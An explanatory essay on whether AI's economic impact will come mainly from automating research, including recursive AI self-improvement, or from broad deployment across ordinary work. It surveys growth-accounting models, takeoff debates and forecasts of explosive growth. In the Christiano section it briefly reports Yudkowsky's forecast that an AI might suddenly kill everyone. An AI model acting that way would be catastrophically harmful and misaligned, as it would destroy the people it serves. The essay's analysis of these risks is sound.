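# Research automation or broad deployment: where AI's transformative effects will come from

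## What the two sides disagree about, and the economics needed to follow them

Artificial intelligence (AI) can increase economic output in two ways. Firms and households can use it for work that people now do, such as bookkeeping, driving or answering customers. Scientists and engineers can use it for research, whose results make other work more productive. AI research is a special case because AI systems can help build better AI systems, which might then do the next round of research faster.

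Hardly anyone in the debate denies that AI will both automate research and be deployed broadly, but they disagree about which will matter more. On the research-first view, AI's largest effects will come from automating research, especially AI research, before or instead of broad automation. On the deployment-first view, they will come from automating ordinary work across the economy. The research-first view grew out of the old idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) gave the best-known statement of the deployment-first view in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, arguing that research and development (R&D) accounts for only a small part of economic growth.

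### Four questions

"Which will matter more?" combines at least four questions, and people who are answering different ones can argue for a long time without actually disagreeing.

- Value: which use of AI adds more to what people produce and pay for?
- Growth: which use does more to raise the rate at which output grows?
- AI progress: which use does more to speed up the improvement of AI itself?
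- Order: will AI take over research before most other jobs, or after them?

A use of AI can be valuable without permanently raising growth, because a gain can be large and still happen only once. Suppose AI took over every supermarket checkout tomorrow and never improved again. Output would rise, and then growth would return to its old pace. Economists call this a level effect. Level effects can look like lasting growth for a long time, though. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), the Stanford economist Charles Jones attributes more than 80 per cent of the growth in American income per person since 1950 to changes that cannot go on forever, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people working in research.

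The uses of AI that create the most value may also differ from those that most speed up AI progress. A company might run 95 per cent of its AI systems for paying customers, in call centres and accounts departments, and keep 5 per cent for its own researchers. The customers' work could be worth far more than the researchers' work, even if the researchers' 5 per cent doubles the speed at which the company's next model improves. Someone could then consistently answer "deployment" to the value question and "research" to the AI-progress question.

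One objection to this example is that the customers' fees pay for the chips that train the next model, so deployment also speeds up AI progress. That is true, and it is the simplest case of the economic feedback loop, in which AI raises output and people reinvest part of that output in chips, data and machines that allow more AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this loop can run through a single firm's revenue as well as a whole country's output, and that the single-firm version is plainly operating already. In the software feedback loop, better AI does better AI research on the same computers, which produces better AI. Much of the AI-progress question is about how strong these two loops are.

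An answer about AI progress also doesn't settle the question about growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities (skill at measurable AI research tasks) from broad ones (skill at the wide range of paid work in the economy). If AI systems improve quickly at the narrow tasks and slowly at the broad ones, AI research can accelerate while national output does not. The order in which jobs are automated is a separate question, since research could be automated first and add little to growth, or last and add a great deal.

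Erdil and Barnett answer "deployment" to all four questions. Research-first arguments tend to rest on the questions about AI progress and the order of events, so evidence that ordinary work is worth more money than research is not directly relevant to those arguments.

### Output, capital and what is left over

Both sides borrow their arithmetic from the economics of growth, and most of it starts from one formula, the production function:

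Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Y is output. K is capital, meaning machines, buildings, software and the like. L is labour, usually in hours. A is total factor productivity (TFP), which covers everything that lets the same capital and labour produce more. The number a lies between 0 and 1, and under the usual assumption of competitive markets it equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. For American private business that share averaged 0.35 between 1950 and 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

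The exponents are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another, with everything else held constant. If the price of petrol rises 10 per cent and drivers buy 3 per cent less of it, the elasticity is −0.3. In the production function with a at 0.35, one per cent more labour gives 0.65 per cent more output, and one per cent more capital gives 0.35 per cent more. A firm that adds 10 per cent to its machines without hiring anyone gets only about 3.4 per cent more output, which is why adding capital alone runs into diminishing returns.

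Growth accounting applies the formula to history. Statisticians can measure output, capital and hours, but not A, so they work out what capital and labour explain and assign the rest to TFP. For output per hour:

growth of Y/L = growth of A + a × growth of K/L

The last term is capital deepening, growth in the amount of capital per worker (or per hour worked). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports the official American figures for 2025, when output per hour outside farming rose 2.2 per cent. Capital per hour rose 2.3 per cent, which contributed 0.9 of a percentage point to that growth. Changes in the age and education of the workforce contributed 0.4, and growth in TFP, the remainder, contributed 0.8. (These add up to 2.1 because of rounding.) From 1987 to 2025, output per hour grew 2.0 per cent a year and TFP grew 0.9 per cent.

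The TFP line is not a pure measure of technology, and the capital line includes growth that technology caused. Overlooking the second point is the more serious mistake. If an engineer invents a better loom, and a mill owner spends part of the proceeds from the higher output on more looms, the Bureau's method credits the extra looms to capital deepening, although nobody would have bought them without the invention. Jones avoids this by measuring capital relative to output instead of hours. That ratio has barely moved since 1950, so in Jones's version capital contributes roughly nothing to the 2 per cent annual growth in income per person. Education contributes 0.5 of a point, a higher employment rate 0.2, and TFP 1.3. The TFP figure is larger than the Bureau's partly because it is in different units, since Jones divides the growth of A by 1−a.

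In one of the two methods, growth is attributed to the inputs that increased, and in the other, to whatever made it worthwhile to increase them. Any estimate of the percentage of growth explained by research therefore depends on which method is used, even when the data on research are the same.

A smaller complication is that the Bureau counts R&D as capital, so what firms earn on their own research appears under capital, and TFP mainly captures the benefits that spill over to others. In 2024, R&D contributed 0.7 of the 2.7 percentage points of growth in capital input. With capital's share near 0.4, that added roughly 0.3 of a point to output growth.

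### Research and the other sources of productivity

Research is only one source of TFP growth. The Bureau defines R&D as "creative work undertaken to increase the stock of knowledge" in order to find new products or improve old ones. TFP can also rise when workers get faster at a job by repeating it (which economists call learning by doing), when managers reorganise a warehouse, when a technique that the best firms have used for ten years reaches the others, and when people and money move to places where they produce more. Jones estimates that this last effect adds about 0.3 percentage points a year in the United States, drawing on a study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans, but stresses that the number is very uncertain.

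The distinction matters here because deployed AI could raise TFP with no researcher involved. An AI bookkeeper working for ten thousand small firms would bring the best firm's method of chasing late invoices to all the others. That gain would come from spreading a known technique, so it would count in favor of the deployment-first side.

The boundary of what counts as research is blurred, however. After taking out the 0.3, Jones attributes the remaining 1.0 point of TFP growth to "ideas", which is half of all growth in income per person and far more than formal R&D departments could account for on a narrow count. Jones also suspects that official statistics undercount research effort, since they rarely include the work of starting a new kind of firm, which arguably counts as research. Research therefore drives most long-run growth if all of this is included, but little if only R&D budgets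 are.

Any number of people can use the same idea at once, which is not true of ordinary labour. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once. Economists call ideas nonrival for this reason. As a result, research can raise output by far more than the researchers' pay would suggest, and the firm paying for the research may capture only a fraction of the gain.

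### Why ideas get harder to find

Against this stands a long record of diminishing returns. Jones's equation for it, in its simplest form, is:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology they produce, and R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of discovery. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size could improve technology by the same percentage every year forever. If β is above 0, the same team's percentage improvement shrinks each year, and steady progress requires more and more researchers.

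The extra research effort needed depends heavily on β. Jones reports a β of about 3 for the American economy as a whole. If λ is 1, each doubling of A then requires eight times the research effort to keep growth at the same rate. For computer chips, β is about 0.2, so each doubling requires only 15 per cent more.

The chip figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which counted the researchers behind Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The doublings continued on schedule, but each now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Even so, chips are the favourable case, because density rose by a factor of several hundred thousand while research effort rose 18-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the research increase by the logarithm of the density increase gives the 0.2.

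The research-first argument adds the assumption that the researchers are AI systems whose effective number rises in proportion to A, because better software lets the same computers run more or better systems. Then R grows along with A, and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller, even though the AI systems keep improving. With λ at 1, the chip value of β would give acceleration and the whole-economy value would give a slowdown. Neither value was measured on AI software, whose own β is one of the main things in dispute.

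This kind of acceleration continues even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues call it self-sustaining. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because full automation does not determine the size of β.

### Substitution and bottlenecks

The calculation above assumed that research needs only researchers. Usually a job needs several things at once, so the result also depends on how well more of one makes up for a shortage of another.

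The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one per cent. A bakery can switch from butter to margarine when butter gets expensive, so their elasticity is high. The elasticity for flour and oven time is close to zero, because when the bakery's only oven is already running all day, more flour won't produce more bread.

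An elasticity of substitution of 1 is the dividing line. The table shows what happens when two inputs start out equally important and one becomes more plentiful while the other stays fixed. The entries follow from the standard formula for combining inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times as much of one input | With 100 times as much | With an unlimited amount |
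|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 3.7 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | no limit |

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling on output. Economists call this a bottleneck. The production function given earlier has an elasticity of exactly 1 between capital and labour, so it has no bottlenecks. This makes it useful for accounting but risky for forecasting what happens when one input grows very rapidly.

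Jones and Tonetti prefer the phrase "weak links". They model output as produced by many tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so total output stays finite even with unlimited amounts of most tasks. Surveys of estimates for capital and labour support this choice, typically finding a median of about 0.5. Jones and Tonetti also test whether computing is a weak-link input. If it is, then as computing becomes abundant, its price should fall faster than its use grows, and its share of income should shrink. Computers' share of American business income did fall, from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, while computing power grew enormously. Jones (2026) observes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that nobody is 100 million times more productive than in the 1970s, even though a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had to work with then.

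None of this evidence comes from inside an AI laboratory, so applying it to one is a judgement call, but it does show that we should look for the weak links. For broad deployment, these are the tasks that machines still cannot do, and automating each one raises the limit on output. In AI research, the most likely weak link is experimental compute, the computing power a laboratory uses to run experiments. If AI researchers and experimental compute combined like the two inputs in the table's first row, a laboratory with unlimited AI researchers and no new chips could at most double its research.

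## Before March 2025: how the research-first forecast arose

The idea that machines might design better machines is almost as old as the computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the intelligence explosion to a 1959 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good. Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how it might happen. Engineers would start with a machine that had a small lizard's innate intelligence, and then spend far more money to match a human baby's. They would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good expected "an explosive development in science" at this stage, with medicine making giant strides every month. Ordinary work came later in the story, when the main machines designed robots efficient enough to cause unemployment. So the research-first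 order of events was already there in 1962. (Good's guess for the date was 1978.)

I. J. Good gave the famous version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

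The argument shows that each machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how long the work would take. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, the successor manages a 5 per cent improvement, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Returns can fall less steeply than this and still prevent an explosion. In Jones's equation, progress slows whenever β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, is larger than λ.

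Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and thought it "odds on" that there was none. One of the book's editors was less sure, and added a note to the 1962 essay warning that some scientific problems might delay even a very good AI for a very long time.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of a system's improvement as the effort and skill put into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for a reading group, Bostrom expected the effort to rise as AI attracted investment and started contributing to its own design, and thought the difficulty would probably fall. That second expectation is doubtful, since Bloom and colleagues later found research getting harder, both in chips and across the economy. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for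 AI Safety*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) accepted diminishing returns at every level of self-improvement, from hardware to goals, but argued that a mild form of superintelligence could still result.

### One project or a whole economy

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. They debated again in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky thought a single project might build an AI that improved itself until it outclassed everyone else. Hanson expected growth to come from many firms and trades that copy, buy from and learn from one another.

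Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It picks a set of tools useful for improving one another, spends millions improving them, and keeps the results to itself. Eventually its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of the funding. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate from a large community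 of people who build and use the tools.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop lacked recursivity, his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He used recursivity, together with the advantage that past wins give in future rounds, to explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson answered that he could not see why AIs would have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

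Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence than Hanson claimed. The tools improved, but the engineers using them had the same brains as before, so one essential input stayed fixed. AI systems that did the engineering themselves would remove that limit. The point about small insights is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on who does the designing. If the insights come from watching thousands of customers use a product, an AI used only in a laboratory will lack them, however clever it is. Whether AI improves mainly through laboratory research or through wide use is still one of the main disagreements between the two sides.

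The old debate only partly matches the new one, though. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly about concentration, which is a separate question, because many firms could automate research at once and one firm could automate most ordinary jobs. Hanson comes closest to the deployment-first view in his own forecast, in which software copies of human brains, cheap to duplicate, would enter the economy as workers and quickly change the labour market. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, points out that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, which makes this part of Hanson's position less relevant.

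Yudkowsky eventually took up the question Good had skipped, which was what returns a mind gets when it reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. In the technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he called this an open problem.

### Christiano: weaker AI comes first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano revived the case for gradual change without relying on Hanson's brain copies. He expected a "slow takeoff", in which world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would mean growth averaging 19 per cent a year over those four years, about six times as fast as the world economy has grown recently.

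The argument is that a slightly worse AI is easier to build than an incredibly powerful one, so somebody will build it first. The slightly worse AI would be almost as useful, so it would already have transformed the economy by the time the powerful one arrived.

Yudkowsky accepted a version of the first step and rejected the second. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) goes through Christiano's essay passage by passage. Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the chimpanzee, which has at least 95 per cent of the human brain's design but far less than 10 per cent of the human effect on the world. Christiano had anticipated this objection, arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their usefulness in science or industry, whereas AI developers will try to make each system useful. Yudkowsky thought this merely explained away the only relevant case we have.

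Yudkowsky also argued that weaker AI would have trouble entering the economy at all. AI can design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but design time is no longer what delays vaccines. Self-driving cars need permission to use the roads. He therefore expected growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. Yudkowsky used these bottlenecks to support the research-first view, since the slower ordinary work is to automate, the further AI research can get ahead of it. In this dispute, bottlenecks are usually cited against that view.

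Past growth gives Christiano some support. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* found that no doubling of world output since 5000 BC was even three times as fast as the one before it, while a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense requires one more than four times as fast. But growth may have jumped that much around the invention of farming, and Davidson put the chance that AI would cause a jump of more than eight times at over 20 per cent. Output is also a late indicator, because dangerous capabilities could exist long before they show up in economic statistics.

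Christiano's claim is compatible with either view of where AI's effects will come from. The weaker AI that transforms the economy could do so by answering phones or by speeding up research, and both would fit the essay's definition of slow takeoff.

### Davidson's model of both channels

Davidson's full report, which the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published in 2023, put both channels into one model. Davidson used it to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to 100 per cent, with each task weighted by what people earned for it in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable and an organisation could arrange it within a year.

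The model runs in a loop:

1. The size of the largest training run depends on spending, on the price of computing and on the quality of the algorithms. Multiplying these gives "effective compute", so an algorithm that is twice as efficient counts the same as twice as many chips.
2. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks. Davidson's best guess is that full automation takes 10,000 times as much as 20 per cent automation, with anything from 10 times to 100 million times being plausible.
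3. AI takes over tasks in software research, in chip research and in the rest of the economy. Faster research improves algorithms and chips, and a larger economy spends more on the next training run.

Tasks that AI can't yet do act as bottlenecks. If AI takes over half of all tasks, output at least doubles, because people can move to the other half. But even with unlimited AI on its half, output could rise at most eightfold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.67, or fourfold if it is 0.5, the value Jones and Tonetti use.

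The table shows how the forecast changes as Davidson adds each part of the model.

| What the calculation includes | Years from 20 to 100 per cent |
|---|---|
| Rising human investment only, simple version | 8 |
| Rising human investment only, with more of the delays | 12 |
| The same, with AI automating research and ordinary work | 5 |
| Median when the inputs vary across their plausible ranges | 4 |
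| The same, allowing for AI research being easier to automate | 3 |

The median estimate is about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years. Assuming that AI research is easier to automate removes only about one year, so most of the acceleration doesn't depend on that assumption.

The model is still closer to the research-first view than "both channels" suggests. If AI raises economic growth from 3 to 7 per cent, spending on the largest training run grows only 4 percentage points faster. This is small compared with the growth in effective compute, which Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, expects to be more than fivefold a year. The prospect of automating ordinary work has a larger effect because it attracts investment. In the model, investors "wake up" once AI can automate about 6 per cent of tasks,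 and growth in chip research spending jumps from about 4 to 17 per cent a year. Davidson didn't model in detail whether this money comes from sales of AI products or from outside investors impressed by demonstrations, a difference that is important to the deployment-first side.

Davidson also quantified the step that Good left out, estimating that each doubling of cumulative research spending gives about five doublings in computing per dollar and about 1.25 doublings in the efficiency of AI software. The computing figure agrees with the β of 0.2 from Bloom and colleagues (one divided by 0.2 is five). The software figure is just above 1, the level at which software progress could sustain its own acceleration if nothing else held it back. Davidson called the spending data behind the software figure shaky, and a modest overestimate would mean the true value is below 1.

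The 10,000-fold gap is even less certain. Davidson based it partly on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took about 300 times as much computing to train as GPT-2. He guessed that two more improvements of that size might close the gap. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested a gap of only about 100-fold.

Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, because there is plenty of code to train on, the work needs little handling of physical objects, AI researchers know their own jobs best, and fewer regulations stand in the way. He thought AI could go from being able to do 20 per cent of tasks to nearly all of them in about three years, while putting it into use across the economy would take about ten. His best guess was that superintelligence would follow full automation in less than a year, mainly because so many AI systems could then work on AI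 research.

The model has a serious gap as a way to settle which kind of work creates more value. It covers research on AI software and chips but leaves out the automation of all other research, so new medicines and materials don't raise growth in it.

### What the laboratory leaders wrote

According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the research-first sequence was the dominant view at the AI laboratories by early 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had commented on Davidson's report, gave the fullest version in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In his scenario, AI systems can do an AI researcher's job by about 2027. The laboratories then run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Aschenbrenner recognised that a shortage of computing power for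 experiments could slow this, but thought automated researchers would get much more out of each experiment.

Aschenbrenner said explicitly that AI only has to automate AI research for this to happen, not everything. In his essay, AI "remote workers" also start taking over office jobs, but companies are slow to reorganise around the weaker models, so much of the economic effect could arrive abruptly. Superintelligent systems then solve robotics and automate physical work, and economic growth might reach 30 per cent a year or more. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, follows much the same sequence.

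Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more cautious about the speed and wrote less about AI research. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He did not expect more than this tenfold acceleration because experiments take time, data are scarce, and people and laws slow things down. Most of the essay is about what science could do for health and what growth could do for poor countries. Ordinary work comes at the end, in a section on work and meaning. Amodei expected people to stay useful for a while by doing the parts of their jobs that AI could not, but thought that in the long run AI would become "so broadly effective and so cheap" that the present economic system would stop making sense. This is a forecast of broad automation, although he discussed it as a problem for society and not as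 a source of growth.

OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote more about ordinary work. *Three Observations* (2025) asks readers to imagine a software agent with the skills of a fairly junior engineer, then a million such agents, then the same in every field of knowledge work. Altman compared AI to the transistor, which spread into nearly every part of the economy, but added that faster scientific progress might "surpass everything else". His earlier essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), which Inference Magazine quotes, was closer to the deployment-first view. It describes a future in which AI and robots make goods cheap by replacing the labour that accounts for most of their cost, and robots build both houses and other robots.

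Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the research-first case in interviews. Erdil and Barnett cite one in which he spoke of AI curing all diseases, helping to "solve energy", and bringing "radical abundance". They note that the only route to abundance he described was research.

Erdil and Barnett read too much into statements by Amodei, Hassabis and Altman when they treat them as versions of a single view, that AI will affect the economy mainly by automating R&D. The three were describing what they hoped AI would bring, not estimating how much of its economic effect would come from automating R&D. Someone who talks about curing cancer and never mentions bookkeeping may simply find bookkeeping less interesting. A cure would also be worth far more to patients than it adds to measured output, so Hassabis could be right about what matters most even if Erdil and Barnett are right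 about GDP.

Altman is a partial exception, because he tentatively ranked science above everything else. Aschenbrenner is a complete exception, because *Situational Awareness* depends on AI research being the first job automated. But he could concede that research accounts for little of past economic growth without changing his forecast, which depends on how much AI research speeds up once AI systems do it.

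## How automating ordinary work could speed up growth: models from 2017 to 2026

AI could also speed up growth just by doing ordinary work, with no special role for research. The argument starts from the fact that capital can grow as fast as people save, while labour grows only with the population. Adding machines alone brings diminishing returns, so lasting growth in income per person has to come from total factor productivity (TFP). Population limits TFP too, because it limits the supply of researchers.

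If AI workers could do everything that human workers do, factories could produce workers as well as machines. People would then invest output in both, so neither would become scarce relative to the other, and adding more of both would not bring diminishing returns.

### The reinvestment loop in numbers

Imagine a country with 1,000 workers, each producing one unit of output a year with equipment worth three units. Population and technology don't change. After paying for repairs and replacements, the country saves 20 per cent of its output. It can spend these savings on more equipment for its human workers or on AI workers that do the same jobs. An AI worker costs four units: one for its chips and robot body, and three for the same equipment a human uses.

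The country saves 200 units in the first year. If it spends them on equipment for the human workers, output rises by 2.3 per cent (with a at 0.35). If it spends them on AI workers, it gets 50 of them and output rises by 5 per cent, to 1,050. The next year it saves 210 units, which buy 52.5 more AI workers, and so on. The table shows both cases over more years, along with a third in which the cost of a new AI worker and its equipment falls by 10 per cent a year.

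| Year | Output if savings buy equipment for humans | Output if savings buy AI workers at a constant cost | Output if AI workers get 10% cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| 2 | 1,045 | 1,103 | 1,108 |
| 3 | 1,067 | 1,158 | 1,177 |
| 5 | 1,110 | 1,276 | 1,353 |
| 10 | 1,212 | 1,629 | 2,235 |
| 20 | 1,397 | 2,653 | 19,058 |

With equipment alone, growth drops to 1.3 per cent by the twentieth year. With AI workers at a constant cost, it stays at 5 per cent forever, even without inventions or human population growth, so the AI workers permanently raise the growth rate and not just the level of output. Growth accelerates beyond 5 per cent only if AI workers also get cheaper or better, as in the last column, where it reaches 37 per cent in the twentieth year.

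So reinvestment can sustain growth without research, but growth that keeps accelerating needs another source of improvement. Experience in chip factories might provide some of that improvement. Research would probably provide much of the rest, so the most dramatic deployment scenarios tend to involve some research.

The example also depends on how quickly an AI worker pays for itself. Jones and Tonetti assume that investment is 20 per cent of output, that 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, and that capital is worth 2.5 years of output. If such machines took over all work tomorrow, output would grow by 0.20 ÷ 2.5 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year. Their model economy already grows that fast with human workers. Growth of 30 per cent a year would require capital to produce more than four times as much for its cost, or people to save a much larger share of their income.

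### When machines can do only some of the work

The AI workers in the example could do every job. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models the more familiar case where machines take over tasks gradually and people do the rest. In the model, tasks complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution below 1.

Automating a task then has two opposing effects on the share of income that goes to capital. Owners of machines now earn what workers used to earn for the task, which raises capital's share. But as machines multiply, the automated task becomes cheap, and people spend a smaller part of their income on it. Tractors, for example, replaced most farm workers, and food then shrank as a share of spending. The two effects can cancel out, so that automation continues for a century while growth and capital's share both stay roughly constant, which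 fits the historical record fairly well.

The underlying idea is the economist William Baumol's "cost disease". Productivity barely rises in some services, such as nursing or live music, and these services take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

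In the simplest version of the model, neither people nor machines get better at any particular task. Income per person grows only because machines take over more tasks and people crowd into the ones that are left. Its long-run growth rate is then:

growth = x ÷ (1 − σ)

Here x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With x at 2 per cent and σ at 0.5, growth is 4 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent would require machines to take over 15 per cent of the remaining tasks every year, or 21 per cent if σ is 0.3. The number of human tasks halves about every 35 years when x is 2 per cent, and in less than five years when x is 15 per cent.

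The 2017 model allows a stable growth path, but as Jones and Tonetti point out, it also allows explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

### Erdil and Besiroglu on explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. They identified three mechanisms that might produce this. An AI workforce could expand much faster than a human one. Automating many tasks within a few years would raise output sharply in those years, even if the gain happened only once. And AI labour could restore increasing returns to scale, so that doubling every input would more than double output.

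Doubling the number of farms, tractors and farmers should roughly double the harvest. But twice as many people also have more ideas, and everyone can use them, so output more than doubles. For most of history, better technology fed more people, whose ideas improved technology further. This loop broke down when richer families started having fewer children, so higher output no longer produced more people. If output could buy AI workers, some of which did research, the loop would resume. Erdil later became a leading critic of the research-first view, but this mechanism does use research. It doesn't require AI research to come first, or to matter more than research on batteries and crops.

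The paper weighs nine objections and finds that most are unlikely to be decisive. One of the more natural objections is historical. In Jones's version, summarised in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, through electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. None of these raised the long-run rate, and perhaps all of them were needed to keep growth from slowing. The usual reply is that each of these technologies left most work to people, so the supply of labour still depended on population. This seems logically sound to me, but it answers the objection only if AI eventually replaces nearly all labour.

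Physical limits are harder to dismiss, because AI can multiply workers and machines but not land or minerals, and these fixed inputs could bring back diminishing returns. The sunlight reaching Earth carries several thousand times as much power as people use, which suggests plenty of room for growth. Land's small share of income today is only weak evidence of that room, because a scarce input takes a larger share of income as everything else becomes abundant.

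Governments might also ban AI workers or delay their use. Countries that allowed them would grow faster than the others, which gives governments a strong reason to allow them too, but many countries have rejected nuclear power despite its economic benefits. Erdil and Besiroglu left open how strict regulation would be, how severe physical bottlenecks would be, and how fast automation would happen. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted.

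### GATE: computing power sets the pace

The research group Epoch AI turned several of these ideas into a simulation, with Erdil as lead author. Epoch AI (2025), in *GATE*, presents the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. "Endogenous" means that investment and automation are results of the model, not numbers that the user types in. The model has three connected parts:

1. In the AI development part, spending on chips and on research into better hardware and algorithms produces effective compute, the same measure that Davidson used.
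2. In the automation part, more effective compute lets AI perform more of the economy's tasks. Computing power also runs the AI workers once a task is within their reach.
3. In the economic part, human and AI work combine with ordinary capital to produce output. People consume some of it and invest the rest, including in more computing.

The last step feeds back into the first, which makes GATE a detailed version of the reinvestment example. GATE differs from Davidson's model mainly in how investment works. In Davidson's model, investors "wake up" after AI can automate a certain share of tasks. In GATE, investment responds to expected returns, so spending on computing can surge well before AI does most of the work. Adjustment costs, which make very rapid investment more expensive, slow this surge.

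The model simulates investment, automation and economic growth over time, and users can change its assumptions in an online version. Jones and Tonetti list GATE among the works that show how AI could cause explosive growth. In the model, that growth results mainly from three assumptions. The first is that some finite amount of effective compute is enough to automate all tasks, including physical ones. The second is that people can keep turning output into more computing, and the third is that they invest heavily in advance because they expect automation to pay off. If a task such as rewiring an old house needs a new kind of robot hand rather than a larger training run, the first assumption fails, at least for a while.

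### Jones and Tonetti: history sets the pace

Jones and Tonetti start from past automation instead of computing power. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate what share of them machines had taken over in each decade. In private business as a whole, the share rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

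A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost about the same, so the switch adds almost nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because machines keep improving and people mostly don't. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, within a given task, machines' productivity rose at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving at the same pace, at least 87 per cent of later TFP growth would not have happened.

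This partly supports the deployment-first side, since spreading machines to more kinds of work was essential to past growth. But research mattered too, because ideas made the machines better. The estimate also relies heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If automation actually happened half as fast as estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

A simpler calculation in the same paper shows how much bottlenecks can limit output. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of spending, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)). The table applies this formula to three cases.

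| What machines do without limit | Output if σ is 0.3 | Output if σ is 0.5 | Output if σ is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (a third of the economy) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of everything | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

These gains would raise the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate, but they could look like a boom while they lasted. A 50 per cent gain spread over ten years would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth.

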